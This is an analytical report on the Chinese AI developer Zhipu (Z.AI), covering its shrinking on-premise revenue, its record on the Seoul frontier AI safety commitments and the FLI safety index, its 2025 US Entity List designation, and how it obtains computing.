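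OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject. A month earlier it had launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build AI infrastructure and use its models. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground* noted that the two companies were pursuing many of the same customers. The newsletter was written for readers in Washington, and OpenAI stood to gain if American officials saw its foreign deals as part of a contest with China. OpenAI disclosed this interest in passing, when it promised to keep reporting on Chinese progress as it developed the programme.

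This is a good reason to check OpenAI's claims, but they were largely right about what Zhipu was trying to do. A Zhipu executive had described much the same sales campaign two months earlier, and the company's prospectus later confirmed some of the work in Southeast Asia. However, OpenAI gave readers little help in judging how much Zhipu had achieved.

Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says China's Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing's global AI push*, and no later reply has come to light. Some Chinese media treated OpenAI's warning as a compliment. Fast Technology's *OpenAI's latest Chinese competitor named* (2025) said that OpenAI regarded Zhipu as a leading Chinese developer with remarkable results overseas. It presented the rivalry as healthy competition, in a much friendlier tone than OpenAI's. The warning was useful publicity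 for Zhipu, which was preparing to sell shares.

### The decline of on-premise sales in 2026

On-premise deployment, which involves installing and adapting models, still brought in 74% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, but it was becoming less profitable. Subtracting the cloud business's gross profit from the total leaves an on-premise gross margin of about 49%, down from 66% in 2024. The company's overall gross margin fell from 56% to 41%. Yicai Global's *Zhipu's Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles* attributes this fall to the growth of less profitable cloud sales, but the lower on-premise margin also contributed.

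In the first half of 2026, on-premise revenue fell by a fifth from a year earlier, to RMB 128.7 million, while cloud revenue rose to RMB 825.2 million. The on-premise share of the total dropped from 84.8% to 13.5%. In July, before the half-year results came out at the end of August, KGI still described Zhipu as giving equal emphasis to cloud and on-premise services, with a "deep focus on government".

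Within the total, revenue from general-purpose models, most of which Zhipu installs on customers' premises, fell from RMB 147.6 million to RMB 67.0 million. Revenue from enterprise agents, systems that carry out tasks inside a company's own software, rose from RMB 13.7 million to RMB 55.6 million. Agents take more work to develop and deliver, which helped lower the on-premise margin to 37.9%.

Z.AI Co., Ltd. presents the decline as partly its own choice. It says it cut back on licensing models to run on customers' own computers and became more selective about industries, and that some customers moved to its cloud service. This is plausible because cloud customers keep paying after an on-premise project would have ended, but a company whose older business is shrinking would be expected to give the same explanation. The cost of delivering and maintaining installed models did not fall as fast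 as sales, so the remaining work became less profitable.

Public institutions still buy from Zhipu, and the company expects their demand for on-premise systems to continue as a supplement to its main business. On-premise systems brought in 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The state's share could be higher or lower, because some on-premise customers may not be state bodies, and the accounts do not show how much state bodies pay for the cloud service. But with millions of cloud users, Zhipu probably depends less on any one ministry than it did in 2024.

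Zhipu published no breakdown of revenue by country for the first half of 2026, so its accounts do not show whether foreign revenue, which had risen in Malaysia and Singapore, kept growing after June 2025. Any on-premise revenue from those two countries in early 2026 was part of the RMB 128.7 million total. Foreign governments may have bought more through the cloud, but renting a model that runs on Zhipu's servers would not give them sovereign AI as Zhipu was selling it in 2025.

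## From May 2024: the safety commitments Zhipu signed and its record on them

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Zhipu and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a list of voluntary promises on managing severe AI risks. The easiest promise to check was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu missed that deadline and had still not published one as of June 2026.

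### Who signed

Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, announced the agreement. Nine of the 16 signers were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company in this group and, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the first to sign publicly. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), listed more signers by 7 February 2025, so Zhipu may no longer have been the only Chinese one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed by June 2026.

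British officials were keen to publicize Zhipu's signature. The UK government called the agreement a world first in its press release and pointed out that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates had joined. An agreement among American companies alone would have been a much smaller achievement for the hosts.

### What they promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in an archive of AI policy documents, sets out a procedure that a company should follow for its most advanced models:

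1. Assess the risks before releasing a model and, where appropriate, before and during training. The company should consider tests by outsiders and by its own government as appropriate.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risk below the thresholds.
4. Continue only if the remaining risk is below the thresholds. If no safeguard is good enough, do not develop or release the model at all.
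5. Give named roles and enough resources to the people who do this work.
6. Tell the public how it is carrying out these steps and what part outsiders play.

A company might set its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. If tests show that a new model can do this, a company that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter that blocks such requests. Zhipu lets people download its models, and anyone with the weights can run them without the filter or train the model further until it stops refusing. Zhipu would therefore have to remove the ability itself before release or keep the weights private.

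The commitments have no inspectors or penalties. They let a company keep details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit, though the company should still share them with trusted parties such as its home government. The promises also cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Zhipu could argue that its models fall short of this, but in January 2025 it advertised its GLM-4 models as benchmarked against the world's best. The deadline for publishing a framework also applied regardless of what a company's next model could do.

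### Zhipu's record up to June 2026

The best evidence on Zhipu's compliance is in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent nine AI companies a questionnaire. Five replied, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them.

| Promise | What Zhipu had disclosed | Verdict |
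|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Confirmed that it had published none | Broken |
| Set thresholds for severe risks | No thresholds | Not published; Zhipu may have internal ones |
| Assess risks before release | Some tests, without results | Possibly kept in part |
| Explain and apply safeguards | Content filters, safety training, emergency plans | Kept in part, mainly for unlawful content |
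| Stop if safeguards are inadequate | No procedure | Impossible to check |
| Assign people and resources | Two committees and a small safety team | Kept in part |
| Explain what part outsiders play | Commissioned no independent tests before release | Little to explain |

Like Zhipu, Mistral had signed but had no framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one, so it was possible even for companies with fast-changing models.

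For GLM-5, its main model in early 2026, Zhipu gave no details of any safety evaluation. Its technical report includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in real software. The institute did not count this as a risk assessment, because Zhipu presented the score as evidence of the model's ability. The same number could be used in a risk assessment if Zhipu stated what score would worry it and what it would then do. (Outsiders later tested the GLM-5 models for dangerous abilities, but their work does not fulfil Zhipu's own promise.)

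### What Zhipu says it does in private

Zhipu may have run tests that it did not publish, and its answers to the questionnaire suggest that it does more than its public documents show. It said it had a written policy of notifying regulators if a model crossed the level of risk at which it would bar release. Such a policy makes little sense without a threshold, so either Zhipu has unpublished thresholds or its answer was imprecise.

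Zhipu also said it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, but had not published it because the field was developing rapidly and the solutions were still uncertain. This is a weak excuse, because the Seoul signers expected their methods to change and agreed to explain the changes in public updates.

In another answer, Zhipu reported deliberately training a model to do something dangerous, to find out what a malicious user could achieve by doing the same. This test matters particularly for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. Zhipu reported using it to test a model's capacity for deception or for acting on its own, and did not select biology, chemistry or cyberattacks. OpenAI used it to test its open-weight model, gpt-oss, on biology and cyberattacks. Those look like the more urgent subjects for a company that releases open weights, although deception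 and autonomy are also reasonable to test.

Zhipu claimed to have all five emergency measures on the institute's list, including a response plan with a named commander, a 24-hour line to government agencies, and a tested ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. These are substantial preparations if they are real, but returning to an earlier model would not affect copies that others have installed or downloaded.

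Zhipu reported a "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. If the centre has only slightly more than ten people, they make up just over 1% of the company's 937 employees at the end of 2025. Other staff may also work on safety, but Zhipu did not list a team for longer-term safety research.

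The institute could not verify companies' answers and had to assume that they were true. Zhipu had an incentive to make its practices sound good. But it also gave unflattering answers, such as admitting that it had commissioned no independent tests before release, which makes its other answers somewhat more believable.

### Safety in the first ESG report

Zhipu AI's first environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, which its board approved on 27 March 2026, describes an ethics review committee that examines models before training and again before launch (Zhipu AI, 2026). Written rules cover a model from the start of the project until the model is retired. Zhipu also holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate is evidence that the company has management procedures, but it does not show that any particular model is safe.

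Most of the detail concerns what the models are allowed to write. Zhipu cleans its training text several times and gives more weight to mainstream media to strengthen "positive" values. Its data labelers follow rules based on core socialist values. When a model is in use, automatic checks cover all its output, staff review the most important cases, and a list of more than 500,000 sensitive words helps block forbidden content. An internal team attacks the system to find weaknesses.

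These measures match China's 2023 rules for chatbots much more closely than they match the Seoul commitments. Blocking a forbidden political phrase doesn't stop a model from helping with a biological weapon. But Zhipu says its filters are also meant to prevent cyberattacks and violent or terrorist content, and its reviewers, attack team and emergency drills would be useful in a programme for severe risks.

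One part of the report addresses fairly directly the Seoul signers' commitment to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased weights. Zhipu limits staff access to what each job needs, encrypts data, and in November 2025 rehearsed its response to data leaks, tampering, a database break-in and phishing. It reports no data leak or cybersecurity incident in 2025.

The chapters on ethics and information security contain no threshold for severe risk, no results from tests of dangerous capabilities, and no conditions under which Zhipu would stop developing a model. In them, Zhipu does say it will not let its technology be used for lethal autonomous weapons or for surveillance that violates citizens' privacy, and that it enforces these limits through user agreements and technical restrictions. It does not explain how it could enforce them on downloaded models.

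### The Chinese pledge and a call to halt superintelligence

Zhipu has done better on a domestic pledge. In December 2024, it and other Chinese companies made a set of safety commitments organised by an industry alliance with close government ties. The commitments had been revised by July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute lists the revised version for Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Under this version, companies are expected to name a leader for AI safety and security, set up specialist teams to assess risks, and protect the software and hardware on which their models run. Zhipu's committees and Safety Center fit these requirements quite well.

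A company can meet such requirements without telling outsiders what risk it would refuse to take, the central question in a Seoul-style framework. One of the institute's reviewers dismissed the commitments that companies without frameworks had signed as "generic". This is a bit harsh, since naming a responsible person is a sensible start, but it explains why Zhipu got little credit for signing.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, has personally signed statements that go further than the company's commitments. In March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, he signed the Beijing statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. It proposed red lines for AI, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In October 2025, he signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing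 superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. He was the only chief executive of the nine companies in the index to sign that letter.

Zhang's signature on the letter is hard to reconcile with his company's ambitions. In its ESG report, Zhipu describes its goal as exploring the upper limit of AI and building models that match or even exceed human abilities in language, reasoning, sight, hearing and tool use. This doesn't strictly contradict the letter, since superintelligence usually means something well beyond that, but a company that took the letter seriously would be expected to say where it would stop.

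Zhipu has been less involved in other international schemes. By June 2026, it had taken no public position on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It had not submitted a report to the G7's Hiroshima process, in which developers describe their safety practices, though the institute noted that Zhipu is not based in a G7 country.

### The safety index

Seven experts grade the companies in the index. They average their grades within each of six areas, and then average the areas on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Zhipu's results fell between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer edition:

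| Area | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F |
| Current harms | D | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F |
| Information sharing | C− | D |
| Overall | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |

Zhipu came fifth both times, out of eight companies and then out of nine. In July it was effectively tied with Alibaba, 0.01 points ahead, and well behind Anthropic, which led with 2.66.

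The low grades mostly reflect missing documents. Zhipu had no safety framework, no public policy to protect employees who report dangers, no published description of how its models should behave, and hardly any risk assessment to grade. The reviewers gave it some credit for its safety team and emergency preparations, and thought it more open than its Chinese competitors. They harshly criticized it for leaving its strategy for highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

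The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety from poor transparency, because it relies mainly on what companies disclose. This is the most serious weakness of its method, since a careful but secretive company would get a bad grade. The weakness matters much less for judging whether Zhipu kept its Seoul commitments, which included transparency, than for judging how dangerous GLM is.

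The grades also depend on the experts who give them. The experts use no fixed weights within an area, not all of them grade every area, and the panel gained a member in 2026. Zhipu's fall from D+ to F in risk assessment is therefore weak evidence that the company started testing less. Only one of the seven experts, Yi Zeng of Renmin University, works in China, although the institute gave all of them a summary of Chinese regulations to reduce bias.

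Two of the ten measures of information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed the superintelligence letter, which the institute also organised. Both favour Zhipu. Even someone who thinks the letter wise could doubt that a company should score points for agreeing with the institute that grades it.

The advice to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek is identical, including the remark that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment". Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments and answered the questionnaire, while the other two had done neither. Giving all three the same advice may be fair, since none had a framework, but Zhipu can learn little from it about how much its extra openness counted.

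Companies that publish a safety framework do not always keep to it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. Outsiders could identify these retreats only because the companies had put their commitments in writing, and Zhipu has published nothing comparable against which the public could judge it.

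### Why Zhipu signed

Zhipu's motives for signing are not on record. Conviction probably played some part, since Zhang signed the Beijing statement before Seoul and the superintelligence letter well after it, when the second signature was unlikely to win many customers. Tang Jie, the chief scientist, has also acknowledged the need to prepare for existential risks. But if the company's leaders cared a great deal, they could have published at least a short framework with little effort.

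Access to foreign markets is at least as good an explanation. In 2024 Zhipu was starting to sell to Southeast Asia and seeking business in the Gulf, where a government might hesitate to run a Chinese model on its own servers. Being listed alongside Google, Microsoft and two Emirati organisations could reassure such a government. This would also explain why Zhipu signed and then did so little, since most of the publicity came on the day of the announcement. But there is no evidence that any customer asked about the commitments.

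The case that Chinese officials encouraged Zhipu to sign is weaker. China did not join the ministerial statement on severe AI risks that 27 countries and the European Union agreed at the same summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Beijing may still have approved in private, as a company with so many public-sector customers would be unlikely to sign if it expected officials to object. The commitments also made approval easy, because they let companies consult their home governments on thresholds and share information with them that they withhold from the public.

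### What the signature was worth in Washington

The United States was one of the 27 countries. In January 2025, it put Zhipu on the Entity List, saying that the company's research advanced China's military modernisation. Less than four weeks before the Paris deadline, Zhipu said this had no factual basis and, in a statement that Geopolitechs translated, promised to adhere to "the highest safety standards".

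American officials cannot have put Zhipu on the Entity List as punishment for failing to publish a framework, because the framework was not yet due. The designation is also not a convincing excuse for missing the deadline, since Zhipu had already had almost eight months to write the framework, and Mistral, which faced no such restriction, missed the deadline too. The designation did reduce what Zhipu could hope to gain from pleasing the US government, but the company kept cooperating with Western safety groups afterwards.

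Signing the Seoul commitments did not keep Zhipu off the US Entity List, and there was little reason to expect that it would. The commitments concern whether a developer can keep a dangerous model under control, while the US objected to whom Zhipu's research helped. A company could keep every Seoul promise and still supply an army. Such a pledge may help a Chinese company with customers and researchers abroad, but it is unlikely to do much to counter a national security case.

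A promise about military customers would have been more relevant. Zhipu's closest commitment is the rule against lethal autonomous weapons in its ESG report, which appeared more than a year after the listing. That rule doesn't cover most of what an army might want from a language model, such as analysing intelligence, planning supplies or writing software.

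## January 2025: the US Entity List designation

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. The department explained its decision in one sentence of the rule, published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register (2025). It said that Zhipu and nine related companies advance China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but did not describe a military project, customer or product.

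From that day, anyone supplying one of the ten companies with any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needed a licence, and applications faced a presumption of denial.

### The ten companies

The parent company appears on the list as Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with "Zhipu AI" and "Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology" as aliases. Five of the other entities are also in Beijing: Lingxin Intelligent, Yuanyin Intelligent, Zhipu Future, Zhipu Linghang and Zhipu Qingyan. The remaining four are Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang, Nanjing Zhihu Information, Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu and Shenzhen Zhipu Future.

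The department gave the same reason for all ten. Lingxin is a chatbot company that Zhipu bought in 2023, and Zhipu Qingyan shares its name with Zhipu's consumer app. The department probably listed such subsidiaries because Zhipu owned them, without finding that each had done military work.

The entries also show that Zhipu had subsidiaries in Hangzhou and Shanghai by January 2025, before it announced investments from those cities' funds in March and July. It therefore can't have created them in response to the announcements, though talks with the cities may have begun much earlier.

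The ten listed entities do not include Zhipu's other subsidiaries at the time, such as the Tianjin company it set up in October 2024. The listing did not automatically cover them because a subsidiary is a separate legal person. But a seller who knew that the Tianjin company would pass a server on to its parent in Beijing would still need a licence.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, tried to close this gap. Its Affiliates Rule extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have covered every subsidiary Zhipu had at the end of that year. The rule had been in force only briefly when the bureau suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). A later notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*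 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

### How a company gets on the list, and off it

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs it, and the other members come from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote, so any one member can block a removal or change. The rule that added Zhipu does not include the members' votes.

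The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has taken part, is taking part, or poses a significant risk of taking part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

Officials must therefore be able to point to particular facts, and a general suspicion of Chinese technology isn't enough. But the standard is fairly low. American courts use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" for what a police officer needs to stop someone briefly in the street, which is far less than a conviction requires. The committee may also act on a risk before it materialises, and it does not have to publish its facts or show them to the company.

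For most new regulations, a US agency has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Entity List rules are exempt under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and a general exception for military and foreign affairs, so Zhipu had no formal opportunity to answer the allegation before the rule took effect. There is a good argument for acting without warning, since a company that expected to be listed could stock up on American equipment, but that risk does not justify withholding the government's reasons afterwards.

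A listed company can write to the committee's chair to ask that its entry be removed or changed, and explain why. The committee reviews the request and votes, and the bureau sends the company a written decision. A company that doesn't know which facts the committee relied on will find it hard to rebut them. The courts offer little help, because the 2018 law also exempts these decisions from most of the usual judicial review of government agencies.

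A petition can succeed for reasons unrelated to the original concern. In the same rule that listed Zhipu, the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, after a review under this procedure. It said their removal would help the United States and India cooperate on energy and secure supplies of critical minerals.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the official in charge of export controls, presented the additions as consequences for helping China's military and the removals as an incentive to work with the United States. Zhipu's chances of removal may therefore depend more on relations between Washington and Beijing than on how well it answers the allegation.

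### What needs a licence

The licence requirement applies to exports from the United States, re-exports from other countries and transfers inside China whenever a listed company is a party to the deal.

Under the listing, even a Chinese company selling within China needs a US licence to supply Zhipu with an American-made server, because American-made goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. The most powerful AI servers already needed a licence for any buyer in China, so the listing made more difference to ordinary servers, which most Chinese companies could still buy freely. Goods already on their way to a port of export on 16 January 2025 could go ahead without a licence if they left before 18 February.

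A foreign-made chip needs a licence only if one of several US rules covers it. Some depend on how much controlled American content a product contains, and others on whether the manufacturer used American technology. A separate rule covers advanced AI chips bound for China, including those that Nvidia designs and a Taiwanese factory makes. A simple foreign chip with little American content would generally not need a licence for delivery to Zhipu.

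Some other companies on the Entity List have a marking called footnote 4, which extends the license requirement to many more foreign-made products that depend on American technology or equipment. Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had received this marking, but none of the ten entries has it.

The rules are less clear on whether Zhipu can rent computing time from an American cloud company. Export controls cover goods, software and technology, and the department has traditionally treated remote use of a computer as a service because the machine stays where it is. On this reading, the Entity List alone does not require a licence for Zhipu to run its own software on a rented server. The cloud company would need a licence if it also sent Zhipu software or unpublished technical data subject to the EAR.

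Other US rules might still prohibit the rental, for example if the cloud company knew it would support military intelligence. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that US restrictions now covered some advanced computing outside China. The article doesn't identify the rule, but a cloud company would be unwise to rely on the older reading without checking that it still holds.

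An American who buys Zhipu shares does not need an export licence, because the purchase sends no goods, software or technology to the company. The relevant rules for investors are the Treasury's. The Treasury restricts US investment in companies on its list of China's military-industrial complex companies, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A company can be on the Entity List without being on the Treasury's. Other Treasury rules on Chinese AI may also apply, especially to private stakes in companies that are not publicly traded, as was the case with Zhipu until January 2026.

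A developer in California who downloads GLM's weights doesn't need a licence either, because the rule restricts what goes to Zhipu. The developer can usually post an improved version for everyone to download, since the EAR exclude most published software, but sending unpublished code to Zhipu could require a licence.

A programmer who uploads an employer's private code to Zhipu's coding service can run into the same problem, because the code goes to a company on the Entity List. Running the downloaded weights on the employer's own computers avoids this.

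### The evidence for the military allegation

The department's sentence could describe very different activities. Zhipu might have built a system for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), worked with a weapons manufacturer, or merely published research and models that the PLA found useful. The word "integration" suggests more than publishing papers, but the department did not explain what Zhipu had integrated or with what.

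The differences matter to anyone deciding whether to deal with the company. Building a system for the PLA would be direct military work, but nearly every good AI laboratory in China publishes useful research, as do some American ones. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at institutes linked to the PLA had built a military chatbot on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. That did not make Meta a Chinese military contractor, and if a PLA unit downloaded GLM, that alone would not show that Zhipu had helped it.

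Some public records could narrow the possibilities. A procurement notice naming Zhipu as a PLA unit's supplier would be strong evidence, although the PLA keeps some purchases secret and can buy through resellers. A paper written with a military university would show cooperation, but its importance would depend on whether the subject was, for example, translation or choosing targets. An agreement with a defence manufacturer might cover weapons or only the manufacturer's office software. The department cited no such records.

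The early GLM papers acknowledge no military funding, which is slight evidence in Zhipu's favour. The GLM-130B licence's ban on military use is weaker evidence, because it restricted people who downloaded the model, not Zhipu itself. The MIT licence Zhipu later used has no such ban.

Other facts make the allegation more plausible. Tsinghua takes part in military research, and in 2018 You Zheng, then one of its vice-presidents, wrote about the university's plans to combine civilian and military work on AI. But Tsinghua is very large, and this is not evidence about the group that produced Zhipu. Zhipu also has thousands of customers it does not name, so its published accounts could include military sales without outsiders noticing.

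The government may have good reasons for secrecy. If its facts came from an informant or an intercepted message, publishing them could expose the source. But secrecy would also hide a weak case. The finding deserves some weight because more than one department had to agree to it and all of them could see classified material, though outsiders can't learn from it what Zhipu did.

Some people in China suspected another motive. Geopolitechs quoted a Chinese blogger who thought Washington was alarmed by how competitive China's AI companies had become and set out to block a young rival. This doesn't explain the choice of target very well, because DeepSeek and Alibaba had models at least as strong as Zhipu's in January 2025, and the rule included neither company. Zhipu's public customers and state-linked shareholders may have made it a more obvious choice, though neither is evidence of military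 work.

Zhipu was the first company on the Entity List among the Chinese start-ups that were founded to build large models or soon turned to them. Geopolitechs also called it the first Chinese large-model company on the list, but iFlytek and SenseTime, which develop large models alongside older products, had been listed since 2019.

The Defense Department, which has a vote on the committee, keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies and gives legal grounds for each entry. The June 2026 edition, *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), does not include Zhipu. It lists Alibaba and Baidu for ties to China's industry ministry and to the agency that supervises state-owned companies, and Tencent, one of Zhipu's investors, for an indirect affiliation with the PLA.

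These grounds are very broad. Some companies are on the list partly because the Chinese government named them "Little Giants", a title it has given to thousands of specialised smaller firms. If the Defense Department had strong evidence of Zhipu's military ties, it would seem easy to list the company on these grounds. However, the list covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and the department doesn't explain its omissions, so Zhipu's absence is only weak evidence against such ties.

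### Sophgo, listed the same day

The committee was more forthcoming about Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that it added to the Entity List on the same day. The two sets of reasons come from the Zhipu rule and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025):

| | Zhipu | Sophgo |
|---|---|---|
| Companies added | 10, all in China | 16, of which 14 in China and 2 in Singapore |
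| Main reason | AI research that advances military modernisation | Advanced chips that further weapons development and high-tech surveillance |
| Further reasons | None | Supplies Chinese public security bodies; might pass goods to Huawei |
| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Footnote 4 | No | Yes |

The bureau published no documents in support of its case against Sophgo either, but there was public reporting about a specific chip. In October 2024 news agencies reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had stopped supplying Sophgo after finding that a chip it made for the company matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, and how the chip got there can be disputed.

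The Zhipu rule contains a similar contrast. For its eleventh company, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics, which has no apparent connection with Zhipu, the committee identified the technology, its users and the military benefit. It said the company was helping to develop lithography technology, which prints circuits onto chips, for advanced Chinese factories. Those factories could then make chips for military use without foreign equipment.

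This would have been harder to do for Zhipu because a language model has so many uses. The same GLM model could help an officer plan supplies or a city answer questions about its buses. Who Zhipu's customers are therefore matters more than it does for a maker of lithography equipment, but the committee gave no information about them.

Footnote 4 is the difference with the largest practical effect. If a factory in Malaysia uses American equipment to make a simple network chip with hardly any American parts, selling that chip to Sophgo could require a US licence, though selling it to Zhipu normally would not.

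### Zhipu's and Beijing's replies

Zhipu responded on the Chinese social network WeChat in a statement dated 15 January, the day before the rule took effect. It said it "strongly opposes" the decision, which it said lacked a factual basis (Cash, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*, Reuters). In the full text, translated by Geopolitechs, Zhipu said it expected no material effect on its business because it had its own core technology for large models. Most of the rest of the statement describes the company's origins at Tsinghua and its products.

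Zhipu's statement doesn't mention military customers, so its denial could mean that it did no military work, or only that its work did not advance China's military modernisation in the way the US claimed. Zhipu may have seen no need to say more because the accusation was so vague, and a Chinese company might avoid publicly distancing itself from the PLA even if it had never worked for it. A statement that it had no military customers would have been more useful and easier to test.

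China's government usually responds to US restrictions on Chinese AI companies by rejecting the national security argument for them. It did so in October 2026, when the US Department of Homeland Security ordered 102 federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove its software. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and using administrative measures to suppress Chinese companies. The spokesperson also called for the two countries to use their new channel for AI talks.

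Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, made the same objection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Neither ministry's reported remarks dealt with Zhipu, and the order covered DeepSeek. Such replies make Beijing's policy clear, but they aren't evidence of whether a particular company has worked for the PLA.

### Present status and later US measures

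Zhipu was still on the Entity List on 24 April 2026, according to Base's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd*, a page in a database of sanctioned companies. It was not on the Treasury's main sanctions list, which freezes assets. No later removal from the Entity List is known.

Two months after listing Zhipu, the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, where Tang Jie had led the Wu Dao programme, and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology to the Entity List. The company's name looks like a translation of Beijing Chuangxin Zhiyuan Technology, which exchanged technology for Zhipu shares in 2021. If they are the same company, the restrictions now also cover one of Zhipu's early shareholders.

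DeepSeek's case suggests that timing also affects whether a company is listed. A panel of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but as of June 2026 the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Zhipu might also have stayed off the list if its case had come up then instead of in January 2025.

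On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made a different accusation against Zhipu. They warned that six Chinese companies, including Z.AI, had copied abilities from American models on a large scale, according to WaterISAC's summary, *Joint Advisory* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The agencies believed that the companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

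That advisory is a public warning and does not itself create a licence requirement. It also does not strengthen the military case, because a company can copy a competitor's model for purely commercial reasons.

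## 2025–2026: computing supply and business under the designation

In its December 2025 prospectus, Zhipu told investors that its place on the US Entity List had not materially harmed its business. It explained that between 2022 and mid-2025 it had not relied on anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its directors expected no material harm in the near future, assuming that Washington did not expand the rules or add more Zhipu companies to the list. King & Wood Mallesons, the law firm that advised Zhipu on sanctions, agreed.

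But Zhipu provided the computing for GLM-130B, which was trained on 768 Nvidia A100 chips in mid-2022, within the period Zhipu was describing. The US government began requiring licences to send A100s to China that August, which it could do only because the chips were subject to the EAR. Zhipu must therefore have been claiming something narrower than never having used such chips.

### Renting instead of buying

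The most likely explanation is that Zhipu rents most of its computing. In 2022 it spent RMB 14.6 million (about $2.2 million) on computing services for research, enough to cover the estimated cost of renting the chips for GLM-130B. Its long-term assets at the end of that year totaled RMB 62.4 million, about half of what the 96 servers used to train the model would have cost at roughly $200,000 each.

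Zhipu's statement may be legally correct because US export controls have traditionally not covered rented computing, but investors can learn little from it about how much the company depended on American technology. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Zhipu warns more frankly that its computing suppliers depend on global supply chains and that export controls could affect their prices and services.

In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent RMB 1.15 billion on rented computing, or 72% of its research and development spending. That figure does not separate Nvidia chips from Chinese ones. Zhipu's installation guide for GLM-4.5, released that July, gives settings for Nvidia's H100 and H200, whose export to China the US restricts. Someone had presumably run the model on these chips, but it could have been a partner, or Zhipu using machines rented abroad.

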